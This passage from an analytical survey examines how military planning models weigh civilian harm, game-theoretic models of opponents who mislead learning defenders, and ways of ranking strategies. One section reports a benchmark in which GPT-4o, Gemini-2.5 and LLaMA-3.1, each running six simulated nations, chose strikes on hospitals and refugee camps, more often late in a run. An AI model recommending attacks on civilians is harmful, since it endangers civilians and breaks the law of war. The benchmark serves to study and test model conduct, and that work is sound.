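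The side that wants to attack also estimates the military advantage, so it has an incentive to overstate it. Even an honest estimate can be very large. In the twelve-day war used earlier to illustrate Pugh's shadow values, an airfield attack on the first day gains about 132 points. At 2 points per death, the attack would be allowed with up to 66 expected civilian deaths. On the eleventh day, the same attack destroys the same number of aircraft but gains only 1.2 points, and a single expected death would rule it out. A lawyer could object that most of the 132 points come from a chain of later battles and are therefore not a "concrete and direct" advantage. The formula M − λh has no term for that distinction, so the staff would have to exclude such gains from M.

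### Ceilings and casualty cut-offs

A ceiling on civilian harm does not depend on the stated military advantage, so nobody can get around it by exaggerating a target's importance. It is also easy to check before an attack, and someone outside the unit can set it.

One such number used by US forces is the non-combatant casualty value, the number of civilian deaths that planners expect from a strike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites two historical cut-offs from Gregory McNeal's 2014 study of leaked documents and testimony. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike with a value of 30 counted as high-collateral. In Afghanistan in 2008, an urban strike with a value of 35 reportedly needed approval from outside the command, as high as the secretary of defense. A strike that reached the cut-off was not forbidden but needed a more senior person's approval, and a strike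 below it was not automatically lawful. For example, a strike expected to kill 29 civilians to destroy one truck would fall below a cut-off of 30, but almost anyone would consider those deaths excessive.

A program that treats such a number as a hard limit also does nothing to reduce harm below it. It would rank a plan with 61 points and 29 deaths above one with 60 points and 4 deaths. Article 57 requires planners to take feasible precautions to minimise incidental harm and, where several targets offer a similar advantage, to choose the one that endangers civilians least. A programmer could add this comparison of targets as a second step, but would then have to decide how close two advantages must be to count as similar.

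Splitting an operation into smaller strikes can also get around the ceiling. Five strikes with 20 expected deaths each all pass a limit of 30, although together they are expected to kill 100 people. A limit on expected deaths also allows a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing 2,000 people, because the average is 20. A fixed penalty per death has the same weakness, as did the fixed points per carrier.

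A ceiling still implies a rate for trading military advantage against lives. With a ceiling of 30, choosing between the two lawful plans in the example means giving up 40 points of advantage to avoid 36 deaths, or about 1.1 points per death. If the daylight raid were worth 1,000 points, the same ceiling would mean giving up about 26 points per death. This rate is the ceiling's shadow price, like that of the tank requirement in the brigade example, and it changes from target to target without anyone choosing it.

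### What a prohibition covers

Several of the treaty's rules are already prohibitions. They protect civilians and drinking water. They also protect dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even those that are military objectives, if an attack might release dangerous forces and kill many civilians. A prohibition works well where the harm is grave and people are strongly tempted to justify it, because someone convinced that destroying a waterworks will end the war cannot get permission by entering a larger number for the attack's military value.

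The prohibition applies to what an attack is aimed at. A program that forbade every plan with any expected civilian death would reject almost any attack near a town, which the law does not require. The program therefore has to classify its targets, and some classifications depend on facts that change. A school is a civilian object until its use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A dam loses its special protection only if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

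Classification is also uncertain. Suppose a sensor gives a 3 per cent chance that a vehicle is an ambulance. A program that refuses every risk of error will never fire at anything, while one that refuses only risks above 5 per cent would fire at this vehicle and has turned the prohibition into another cut-off. Under the treaty, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, but the treaty does not define "doubt" as a probability.

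The three methods work better together. Excluding the waterworks first and then applying the ceiling of 30 leaves the night raid, which a penalty of 2 points also favours. This sequence follows the order of the ICRC's tests more closely than any single method does. But with a ceiling of 45, it would lead to the daylight raid, and the law does not determine whether 30 or 45 is right for this depot.

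### Who has to make the judgement

Another response is to leave proportionality out of the machine's objective. Drinkall quotes the legal scholar Marco Sassoli's view that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law". The duties in Article 57 fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) argues that weighing a detected threat against the risks of a countermeasure depends on the current situation and will usually involve some form of human control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have also affirmed human responsibility.

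*Warfare* (2026) points out that a human operator still decides to deploy an autonomous weapon, and may be a better candidate for blame than the machine. On this view, a commander who enters λ and launches the system has made the judgement herself, much as DeWees and colleagues propose. This establishes who is responsible, but not which tools that person may use.

The treaty's test concerns the advantage of a particular attack, but she may enter λ before she knows which target the machine will find. Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. If the machine is out of contact when a bus stops beside the target, only the machine can cancel or suspend the attack. Entering the values in advance is easier to defend for a warship shooting down missiles over open sea than for a week-long patrol through a town.

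Human judgement does not guarantee consistency. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical response to the experiment by De Wijze and colleagues, argues that the experts' wide disagreement casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance. A machine that gave civilian harm a fixed weight would at least treat like cases alike. But it would apply one of the disputed answers everywhere, so an error that one officer might have made once would recur in every attack.

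### A benchmark of simulated targeting decisions

In October 2025, Drinkall published a test of how language models choose targets without an explicit penalty for civilian harm or limit on it. Each simulation lasts 14 days and has six fictional nations, all run by the same model. It begins when one nation launches a surprise air and missile attack on its neighbour. Each day, every nation chooses up to three actions from a list of 30 and may also send messages. The next day, the nations receive a summary of the consequences, generated with a separate prompt. The model is instructed to treat its decisions as if they affected real lives.

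Of the 15 kinds of strike on the list, five are on military targets such as an airbase, five on "dual-use" targets such as a railway station or power facility, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital. Drinkall did 30 runs each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. Each model had ten runs set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, with the scenario otherwise unchanged.

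Four metrics summarise the results:

- Civilian target rate: the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation
- Dual-use target rate: the same average for dual-use targets
- Mean simulated casualty value: the average number of civilian deaths assigned to each dual-use or civilian strike
- Maximum simulated casualty value: the highest value in each simulation, averaged over the simulations

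| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian target rate | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Dual-use target rate | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean casualty value, days 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean casualty value, days 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The mean casualty value over whole simulations was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Drinkall shows the maximum casualty value only in a chart, where LLaMA-3.1 is highest, and reports that the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and GPT-4o is statistically significant. The civilian target rate differs significantly only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and the dual-use rate does not differ significantly between any of the models. The region had little effect on most results.

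Civilian strikes became more common as the simulations went on. Across all three models, at least one nation chose a civilian strike on 2.5 per cent of the first four days and 25.3 per cent of the last five. A test that stopped after a few turns would have missed most of these strikes.

The civilian target rate is the most informative of the four metrics. The action list describes the hospital strike as destroying a medical complex and the refugee camp strike as causing extensive civilian harm, so a model's choice of either cannot be explained by mistaking a civilian target for a military one. A commander who approved such a recommendation would, on the face of it, be breaking the rule against attacking civilian objects. Drinkall notes that the models themselves cannot break the law, because it does not apply to them.

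The size of the rate is harder to interpret. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. Nations that chose all their daily actions at random would have made about 42 civilian strikes per simulation. All three models made far fewer, but a prohibition permits none. The test also had no human comparison group, and its results apply only to these versions of the models.

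A strike on a dual-use target shows much less. The law has no dual-use category and treats a power station as either a military objective or a civilian object, depending on the circumstances. Even if it is a military objective, the attack may be disproportionate. Judging this requires the expected civilian harm and the anticipated military advantage, but the benchmark assigns no advantage to any strike. It also assigns no civilian deaths to strikes on military targets, although bombing a weapons factory can kill people nearby. A model with a civilian target rate of zero could therefore still recommend disproportionate attacks.

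The casualty values are rough. For each kind of target, Drinkall averaged the deaths in three of the deadliest recorded attacks from 2015 to 2024. The hospital value of 210 is the average of attacks that killed 60, 100 and 471 people, and excluding the deadliest would lower it to 80. Some target labels also differ between the main text, which lists an airport at 64 deaths and a refugee camp at 86, and the appendix, which lists a refugee camp at 64 and a school at 86. Drinkall presents the values as relative indicators, not forecasts.

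The average per strike can also rise when total harm falls. A model that hits one hospital (210) and nine bridges (5 each) has a mean casualty value of 25.5. If it stops hitting eight of the bridges, the expected deaths fall from 255 to 215, but the mean rises to 107.5. Total expected deaths per simulation would be a better measure of harm. The benchmark also cannot distinguish a casualty ceiling from a ban on attacking civilian targets. Every dual-use target has a value of 30 or less and every civilian target has a value of at least 64, so an agent with the Afghan cut-off of 35 as a hard limit would have the same options as an agent forbidden to attack civilian targets.

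### Weights from the spread of the data

In a large simulation, a person may not have time to weigh civilian harm against other aims in every choice. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes calculating the weights automatically, based on how much each ethical measure varies. People design the measures beforehand and choose from a few remaining options afterwards. The paper assumes that a way to measure the ethical attributes already exists.

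They assume that an attribute deserves a high weight if it helps distinguish the options, so they argue that casualties should count for less when the number is high in every scenario and hardly varies.

In one example, an autonomous weapon faces two kinds of operation, each made up of many simulated situations. The program scores each situation for force protection and for proportionality, and a high score is good on both measures.

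| | Average score, operation 1 | Average score, operation 2 | Variance, operation 1 | Variance, operation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force protection | 15 | 8 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Proportionality | 4 | 10 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

For each attribute, the program calculates the share p of the total variance that belongs to each operation. The shares are 0.74 and 0.26 for force protection, and 0.20 and 0.80 for proportionality. It then calculates the entropy of the shares:

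E = −Σ p log p

Entropy measures how evenly a total is divided, and is highest when the shares are equal. The first method weights each attribute in proportion to its entropy. The second, based on information gain, compares the shares with an expert's prior estimate and gives more weight to attributes whose shares differ more from it. The third compares each attribute's entropy with that of the other attributes.

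| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Operation 1 | Operation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Departure from the expert's estimate | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison with other attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

Two of the three methods favour using the weapon in operation 1, where it scores worse on proportionality, and the third favours operation 2. Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgement is important and suggest supplying it through the expert's estimate.

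The formulas do not match the premise. Because entropy is highest when the shares are equal, the first method gives the most weight to an attribute whose variance is the same in both operations, although the premise implies that it should count least. Using one minus the entropy (in bits) would correct this, giving weights of 0.38 and 0.62, and operation 2 would win by 9.25 to 8.15. The overall amount of variation also has no effect, since dividing every variance by a hundred leaves the shares unchanged.

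With two attributes, the third method gives each a weight of one half regardless of the data, because both receive the same score, the sum of the two entropies minus one. The second method gives an attribute no weight if the expert's estimate was exactly right. In the example, she estimated the shares for proportionality as 0.1 and 0.9. If she had given the correct shares, 0.2 and 0.8, proportionality would have had no weight and operation 1 would have won by 15 to 8.

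The spread in expected deaths across the options does not measure how much those deaths matter morally, and a better formula would not change that. Suppose that two raids would each kill 50 civilians. The deaths do not help anyone choose between the raids, because they subtract the same amount from both scores whatever their weight. But they may be the best reason to carry out neither. Once holding fire is an option, the expected deaths range from 0 to 50 and could decide the choice. Adding that option does not change the moral importance of the deaths. A program that had already reduced their weight for lack of spread would be more likely to attack.

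Akay and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that a measure's information content differs from its subjective importance, and assume that the commander has approved a range for each measure that reflects its importance. If she has, the ranges already contain her trade-off between force protection and proportionality. Equal weights would preserve that trade-off, but unequal weights derived from the spread would change it without her knowledge.

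The spread can still help in testing. If civilian harm varies widely between simulated situations, the staff has good reason to run more simulations and find out what causes the variation. Akay and colleagues go further and suggest that an autonomous system could use their weights to decide whether to fire at a target. The data would then determine a decision that Article 57 assigns to people. Even in testing, the commander chooses only among the plans that the program returns, and poor weights may already have excluded the plan that would have killed the fewest civilians.

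## When the opponent's aims are unknown or different

A commander can set her own weights and limits, but the result of her plan also depends on an enemy whose weights and limits differ. In Taylor and Brown's fire-support model the defenders make no choices, so the number of defenders put out of action is a fair measure of what the artillery achieved. If defenders can choose, they may respond to a better weapon by keeping out of its way, and that number then falls as the weapon improves.

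### The enemy who stops fighting

RAND's *A Simple Game-Theoretic Approach to Suppression of Enemy Defenses* (Mesic and Hamilton, 2004) examines this problem for time-critical targets, such as air-defence radars, moving vehicles and missile launchers, which an attacker can hit only during a short period. The enemy largely decides when that period occurs, because a launcher has to leave its shelter to fire. Mesic and Hamilton treat each engagement as a two-player game and ask how an intelligent opponent would respond to different levels of threat. They consider it a worthy goal in itself to paralyse the enemy, so that it decides not to launch missiles or move vehicles.

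A small game with invented numbers shows how counting kills can miss this. An air-defence battery can switch on its radar and fire at a passing aircraft, or stay silent. If it fires, it has a 0.3 chance of shooting the aircraft down, but its radar gives away its position and the attacker destroys it with probability r. If the battery's commander values shooting down an aircraft as highly as keeping the battery, he will fire only if r is below 0.3. The attacker's older anti-radar missile gives r = 0.2, and a newer one gives r = 0.6. The table shows the expected results of 100 raids, each against a different battery.

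| | Batteries destroyed | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| Older missile, battery fires | 20 | 30 |
| Newer missile, battery made to fire in a trial | 60 | 30 |
| Newer missile, battery free to choose silence | 0 | 0 |

In the trial, the newer missile destroys three times as many batteries as the older one. In the war it destroys none, but the force using it loses no aircraft. A staff that ranked weapons by kills would go back to the older missile and lose 30 aircraft in every 100 raids. The loss ratio cannot rank the two missiles because it is zero divided by zero for the newer one, which is undefined. The loss difference, friendly minus enemy, is 10 for the older missile and 0 for the newer one, so it correctly favours the newer missile.

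A program that maximised kills might deliberately weaken the threat. Suppose it can set r by choosing how many anti-radar missiles each raid carries. Kills rise with r up to 0.3 and then drop to zero, so the program would hold r just below 0.3. It would destroy nearly 30 batteries and lose 30 aircraft, whereas with a stronger threat it would lose no aircraft.

Zero kills and zero losses do not prove that the missile worked, since the batteries may have run out of ammunition or moved elsewhere. To find out, the staff could compare how often batteries fire at raids with and without the newer missile. Unlike a destroyed battery, a silent one can start firing again when the attacker runs short of anti-radar missiles, so the attacker has to keep up the threat.

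The battery's choice depends on its commander's values as well as on the missile. He fires if

0.3v > rw

where v is what shooting down an aircraft is worth to him and w is what the battery is worth. If the aircraft are about to bomb his capital, v might be 2.5 times w. He will then fire at any risk below 0.75, and an attacker who counted on silence at 0.6 will lose 30 aircraft in 100 raids. If he expects a long war and values the battery at three aircraft, he will stay silent at any risk above 0.1, even against the older missile. An attacker who expects the war to end within a week might credit the missile for a silence that comes from the enemy's longer planning horizon. Mesic and Hamilton discuss cases like this, in which the two sides disagree about how long the conflict will last or which measures of effectiveness are appropriate. They consider it a great advantage to know the opponent's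 real objectives.

### Opposed aims on different scales

Pugh and Mayberry wanted a single zero-sum payoff for both sides. Anderson asked how much of zero-sum theory still holds when the two sides want opposite things but measure them on different scales. He defined an antagonistic game as one in which any change in outcome that helps one side hurts the other, though not necessarily by the same amount. The Battle of the Bismarck Sea is antagonistic if Kenney counts days of bombing and the Japanese commander counts ships lost, as long as more days of bombing always sink more ships.

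Anderson proved that if neither side chooses at random, an antagonistic game has the same equilibria as the zero-sum game built from either side's payoff. Both commanders therefore still go north in the Bismarck Sea game. Allied planners needed to know how the Japanese ranked the outcomes, but not how strongly they preferred one to another.

The payoff amounts matter once the sides choose at random. Anderson's example is a strength-ratio game, an antagonistic game in which each side's payoff is the reciprocal of the other's. The table gives the payoff to the first side, Blue, for each pair of choices. Where Blue gets 10, Red gets 1/10.

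| | Red option 1 | Red option 2 | Red option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue option 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue option 2 | 1/2 | 10 | 1/10 |
| Blue option 3 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 10 |

If both sides choose option 1, each gets 1. This is an equilibrium because either side would get only 1/2 by switching alone. In another equilibrium, each side tosses a coin between options 2 and 3, and both get the misleading average of 5.05 described earlier. Every equilibrium in a zero-sum game has the same value, but here both sides prefer the second equilibrium to the first.

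Threats can also be useful in a strength-ratio game, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game. Anderson changed one entry, so that Blue gets 1/100 and Red gets 100 when Blue chooses option 2 and Red chooses option 3. Blue can now threaten to choose option 1, which would leave each side with 1, unless Red agrees to choose option 2 with probability 0.98 and option 3 with probability 0.02. If Red complies, Blue chooses option 2 and averages 9.80, while Red averages 2.10. But Red would get 100 by choosing option 3 every time, so Blue would need a way to check that Red was using the agreed probabilities. Anderson proved that any threat in an antagonistic game has to demand a randomised strategy. He noted that a fixed choice would be easier to enforce, for example by dismantling what the other side would need to choose differently.

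### When both sides can lose

Many conflicts are not zero-sum, because some outcomes are worse for both sides. Both may want to avoid attacks on cities, and one may be in a hurry while the other can wait. *Game-theoretic modeling and control of a military air operation* (2001) allows for such differences by treating the operation as a non-zero-sum game that unfolds over time, in which each side has its own objective function. Blue aircraft try to destroy a fixed target, such as a bridge, which Red defends with ground troops and air defences.

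Replacing the enemy's assumed payoffs with its true ones can reverse which strategy a model recommends. Suppose Blue can strike airfields deep inside Red's territory or only those near the front. Red sees which option Blue chose, then either holds back or escalates by firing missiles at Blue's cities. Each cell in this illustrative table lists Blue's payoff first and Red's second.

| | Red holds back | Red escalates |
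|---|---|---|
| Deep strike | 6, −6 | −10, −9 |
| Front-line strike | 3, −3 | −4, −8 |

A planner who treats the game as zero-sum looks only at Blue's payoffs and expects Red to do whatever hurts Blue most, which is to escalate after either strike. Blue would then get −10 from the deep strike and −4 from the front-line strike, so the maximin choice is the front-line strike. But Red's own payoffs are higher if it holds back in both cases, perhaps because Blue would retaliate against Red's cities. Blue's best plan is then the deep strike, which is worth 6, and these two choices form the equilibrium.

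The front-line strike guarantees Blue at least −4 whatever Red wants. The deep strike yields 6 if Blue is right about Red's payoffs, but −10 if Red escalates. The equilibrium advice is only as reliable as Blue's estimate of how Red would compare two outcomes that may never have happened before.

### Several possible opponents

Suppose the deep airfields also house Red's nuclear bombers. Blue's analysts think that Red's leaders might find it intolerable to lose the bombers without responding, so that holding back after a deep strike would be worth −12 to them instead of −6. Red would then escalate after a deep strike but still hold back after a front-line one. Game theorists call each possible set of payoffs a type. If q is the probability that Blue faces the more dangerous type, the deep strike has an expected payoff of

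6(1 − q) − 10q = 6 − 16q

The front-line strike yields 3 against both types, so the deep strike is better only if q is below 3/16, or about 19 per cent.

If Blue has no reliable estimate of q, it can apply maximin to the types. The deep strike's worst result is −10 and the front-line strike's is 3, so Blue again chooses the front-line strike. Blue's guaranteed result rises from −4 to 3 because neither type would escalate after a front-line strike. Ruling out a motive can therefore be valuable even when it doesn't change the plan. The guarantee fails if Blue's list omits the true type, such as a government that had already decided to fire at the cities.

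*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, by Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), describes related methods for Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. If the leader knows the ranges in which the follower's payoffs lie, she can choose a strategy that is robust to small errors. If she knows the probability of each type of follower, she can maximise her average result. She can also try to learn the payoffs by watching how the follower responds.

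In a Stackelberg security game, a defender (the leader) divides her guards among several targets, and an attacker (the follower) then chooses one target to attack. According to *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019), Los Angeles Airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service use scheduling systems based on such models. The paper's example has one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing from attacking the guarded target. He knows how often each target is guarded but not which one is guarded on a given day.

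The defender's maximin strategy is to guard each target half the time, which limits her expected loss to 0.50 whichever target the attacker chooses. If she knows the attacker's payoffs, she can guard A three-quarters of the time. The attacker then expects 0.75 from attacking either target (3 × ¼ for A and 1 × ¾ for B). If he attacks A, her expected loss is only 0.25.

That figure depends on how the attacker breaks the tie. The standard solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that he chooses whichever target is better for the defender. If he tosses a coin instead, her expected loss is 0.50, no better than with maximin. The usual justification for the assumption is that she can guard A slightly less often, so that he strictly prefers to attack A. But if she guards A 74 per cent of the time, he expects 0.78 from A and 0.74 from B, and he might easily misjudge such a small difference.

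*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strategy against an attacker who makes mistakes. It uses quantal response, a standard model in which the probability of attacking target j is proportional to e^(λUⱼ), where Uⱼ is the attacker's expected payoff from target j and λ measures how reliably he picks the best target. At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows he gets closer to always choosing the best target. Applying the model to the guard example with λ = 5 gives these expected losses for the defender.

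| Share of time guarding A | Attacker who makes no mistakes | Attacker with λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 66% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 74% | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 75% | 0.25 if he attacks A | 0.50 |

Guarding A 66 per cent of the time is about the best the defender can do against the attacker who makes mistakes. If the attacker makes none, the defender loses 0.09 more than she would with the standard solution.

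Rahman and colleagues tested the idea in a cybersecurity game. A defender places decoys on a network with real software vulnerabilities, and an attacker chooses which part to attack. The game is not zero-sum because the two sides value the parts differently. Across 25 settings of the game's parameters and 144 scenarios in which the defender had misjudged the attacker, the strategy that allowed for mistakes always beat the standard one, by 46 to 175 per cent. Most of the advantage came from ties in the attacker's payoffs, although Rahman and colleagues had expected it to come from spreading the decoys over more targets. In one version of the game, the standard solution left the attacker indifferent between nine targets, but the defender's payoff ranged from −63.1 to −91.7 depending on which one was attacked. The standard solution assumed that the attacker would choose the target best for the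 defender, so it overstated the defender's payoff by about 17 points.

The attackers in these tests were simulated, so the percentages may not carry over to human opponents. A defender who allows for mistakes also still needs to know the attacker's values. In the guard example, an attacker who valued both targets equally would attack B under the 66 per cent schedule, and the defender's expected loss would be 0.66, which is worse than with maximin.

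### Learning from an opponent who may mislead

The battery commander's past choices show roughly how much he values shooting down an aircraft. If he fires when r is 0.2 and stays silent when r is 0.6, he must value it at more than two-thirds of a battery but less than two batteries. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (2025) studies a leader who makes similar inferences over many rounds. She knows what each action gives the follower on every objective, but not how he weighs the objectives. She can also offer him payments to influence his choice. The follower always takes the action that is best for him at the time, so his choices are reliable evidence of his weights.

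An enemy who knows that someone is studying his choices may have reason to mislead. Suppose the battery's commander values an aircraft and a battery equally but stays silent through ten raids at r = 0.2. He gives up an expected 0.1 each time, or 1 in total. If the attacker concludes that the battery will never fire and sends eight aircraft without anti-radar missiles, the battery can fire at all eight for an expected gain of 2.4, with no risk to itself. The commander's silence would have made both the attacker's kill count and his estimate of the commander's values wrong.

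Gan, Guo and colleagues examine this kind of deception in their guard example. The attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1 to him, the same as B. The defender's learning algorithm uses these false values to calculate that she should guard each target half the time, and the attacker then attacks A.

| | Time guarding A | Attacker's expected gain | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker acts on his true values | 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
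| Attacker pretends to value A and B equally | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The defender cannot detect the pretence, because an attacker who really valued the targets equally might also attack A. Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, the attacker always has an optimal lie that leads the defender to her maximin strategy, which she could have calculated without learning anything about him. If that strategy guards every target some of the time and none all of the time, one such lie is to act as though the game were zero-sum. In that case, the attacker would be happy for the defender to assume that the game is zero-sum, as many combat models do.

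The proof leaves out the cost of the learning period because it assumes the period is short compared with what follows. It also assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretence. An attacker who dropped it, as the battery does in the example, could gain more for a time but would reveal that he had been lying.

The defender can respond by departing slightly from the algorithm's strategy. If that strategy is to guard each target half the time, she can guard B only 49 per cent of the time. An attacker who claims to value the targets equally must then attack B to stay consistent. He gains about 0.5, less than the 0.75 he would get by acting on his true values. For a finite list of possible types, Gan, Guo and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that adjusts the defender's strategy for each type so that none gains by imitating another. Her result against each type is measured as a share of what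 she would have achieved against an honest attacker of that type, and the algorithm maximises the lowest share. In randomly generated games, ignoring deception reduced her result only slightly. The loss was much larger when the list of types always included a zero-sum attacker, and the adjusted strategies sometimes recovered nearly all of it.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* gives the example of a ranger who patrols two conservation areas against a poacher whose payoffs change with black-market prices. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B. If the ranger patrols area 1 for 60 per cent of the time, an honest type A attacks area 1 and an honest type B attacks area 2, which reveals the poacher's type. But type A gains 1 by imitating type B and nothing by being honest, and the imitation lowers the ranger's average payoff from 0.25 to 0. She can adjust her patrols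 slightly so that a poacher who appears to be type B attacks area 2. She then gets −0.005 instead of 0 from a real type B, but type A no longer benefits from imitating him, so her average payoff rises to 0.2475.

Gan, Xu and colleagues also construct games in which a leader who allows for deception can do better, by an arbitrarily large factor, than one who ignores it. The average loss was small in their random games but grew with the number of types. They suggest that deception helps the leader in some of these games, such as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets −2 if neither cooperates and −1 if both do. A follower who falsely acts as if he liked mutual cooperation can persuade the leader to commit to it, which leaves both sides better off. Similarly, an enemy who kept pretending to prefer restraint might spare both sides an escalation. An analyst who scored the leader's software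 by how accurately it inferred the enemy's aims would record the successful deception as an error.

How long an opponent can keep misleading a learner depends partly on what the deception costs him. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a leader who estimates one hidden number in the follower's cost function from noisy observations of his actions. He can depart from his best short-term action to mislead her, but the expected total of his squared departures, multiplied by a constant, cannot exceed a budget C. The leader's regret is the extra cost she pays over T rounds because she does not know the hidden number. For followers who act close to their own interests, the best learning rule limits the worst-case regret to the order of

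max{log T, min{C, T}}

If the budget stays fixed, the regret eventually grows no faster than the logarithm of T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the average loss need not shrink however long the leader watches. An intelligence staff might therefore ask how much the enemy is losing by a supposed deception. A battery that pretends to be timid gives up 0.1 per raid at r = 0.2 and would give up 0.25 if r were 0.05.

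Manipulation can also help the leader. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which her learning rule is biased and the follower, for his own reasons, pushes her estimate back towards the truth. A moderate budget for manipulation then reduces her regret, while a larger one increases it. Their game, which has quadratic costs and a fixed rule for rewarding the follower, is far simpler than an air campaign.

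A leader can also mislead a follower that learns its own payoffs from experience. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) analyses followers that use upper confidence bounds, a learning method that favours actions with a high average payoff or few trials. The leader first rewards one action until its average payoff is high, then switches to a strategy that makes a different action better for the follower. The paper does not claim that this deception benefits the leader in every game.

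In an air campaign, a defender could leave the northern route open until the attacker's planning software ranked it first, then move his air-defense batteries there. Suppose the software ranks routes by their average score, the southern route averages 0.5, and 40 safe flights on the northern route have each scored 1. If every later northern flight scores −1, it will take fourteen of them to bring the northern average below 0.5. Software that gave more weight to recent flights would switch sooner, but it would also abandon good routes more often after a few unlucky losses.

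## Ranking strategies when none beats all the others

Analysts rank strategies by average score, rating, worst case and several other measures. These measures can produce different rankings even when everyone accepts the payoff and knows how each strategy does against every other. The rankings differ most when no strategy beats all the others.

### Three plans in a cycle

In a hypothetical example, two equal fleets meet and each commander picks one of three plans. Plan A beats plan B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. If both commanders pick the same plan, each has an even chance of winning. A win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, so a plan's expected score is its chance of winning.

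| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Game theorists call this cyclic dominance, and rock-paper-scissors is the familiar case.

The simplest test runs every plan x against one fixed opponent y and compares the payoffs u(x, y). Against B, the order is A, B, C. Against C it is B, C, A, and against A it is C, A, B. Each plan comes first in one test and last in another, so the choice of opponent determines which plan ranks first. The test is still the right one if the staff knows the enemy's plan and the enemy can no longer change it.

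The usual alternative is to average over a pool of n opponents:

average(x) = [u(x, y₁) + u(x, y₂) + … + u(x, yₙ)] / n

With self-play included, all three plans average 0.5. If someone adds a second copy of B to the pool, perhaps because two teams submitted nearly the same plan, the average rises to 0.575 for A, stays at 0.5 for B and falls to 0.425 for C, though no plan has changed. A moves ahead because the pool now holds two opponents that it beats.

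A pool of four plans can correctly include two copies of B if half of the enemy's commanders use B. A is then the best choice until those commanders notice and change plans. The average result against the pool is a good measure when the pool matches the opponents a force will meet and those opponents don't react to the force's choice.

### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, gives each player i a rating rᵢ and predicts

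P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant, often 16 or 32, times the difference between the result and the prediction. *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, a 2026 paper, notes that the system is now widely used for other purposes, including ranking language models.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, showed that Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted wins add up to the same total as its actual wins. The ratings therefore don't reflect which opponents a player beat, so Elo has the same weakness as the average. In the fleet example, all three plans have the same rating at first. After the copy of B is added, A is rated about 53 points above B, and C about 53 below it. A's predicted chance of beating C is then 65 per cent, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

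This happens with real programs too. Balduzzi and colleagues compared Elo's predictions with the results of two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and an older program, Zen. One version of AlphaGo used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other a policy network, which proposes moves.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 0.70 | 0.41 |
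| Policy version against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Zen against value version | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Its formula can fit a set of results exactly only if, for any three strategies A, B and C, the logarithms of the odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A add up to zero. In the fleet example, each of these odds is four to one, so the sum is three times the logarithm of 4, which is well above zero.

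Balduzzi and colleagues improved the predictions by giving each player extra numbers. In the smallest version, player i has a rating and a pair (uᵢ, vᵢ), and the formula adds uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ to the difference in ratings between i and j. If the pairs for A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle of the right size, the added term reproduces the 0.8 in every pairing. For the Go programs, the extended system predicted the likelier winner each time. Although the extra numbers improve the predictions, they do not rank the plans, and copies can still distort the ratings.

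Copies of a player can also distort Elo ratings when there is no cycle. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) describe a player A who beats B with probability 0.55 and C with probability 0.9, while B beats C with probability 0.52. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo estimates A's chance of beating C at about 0.63.

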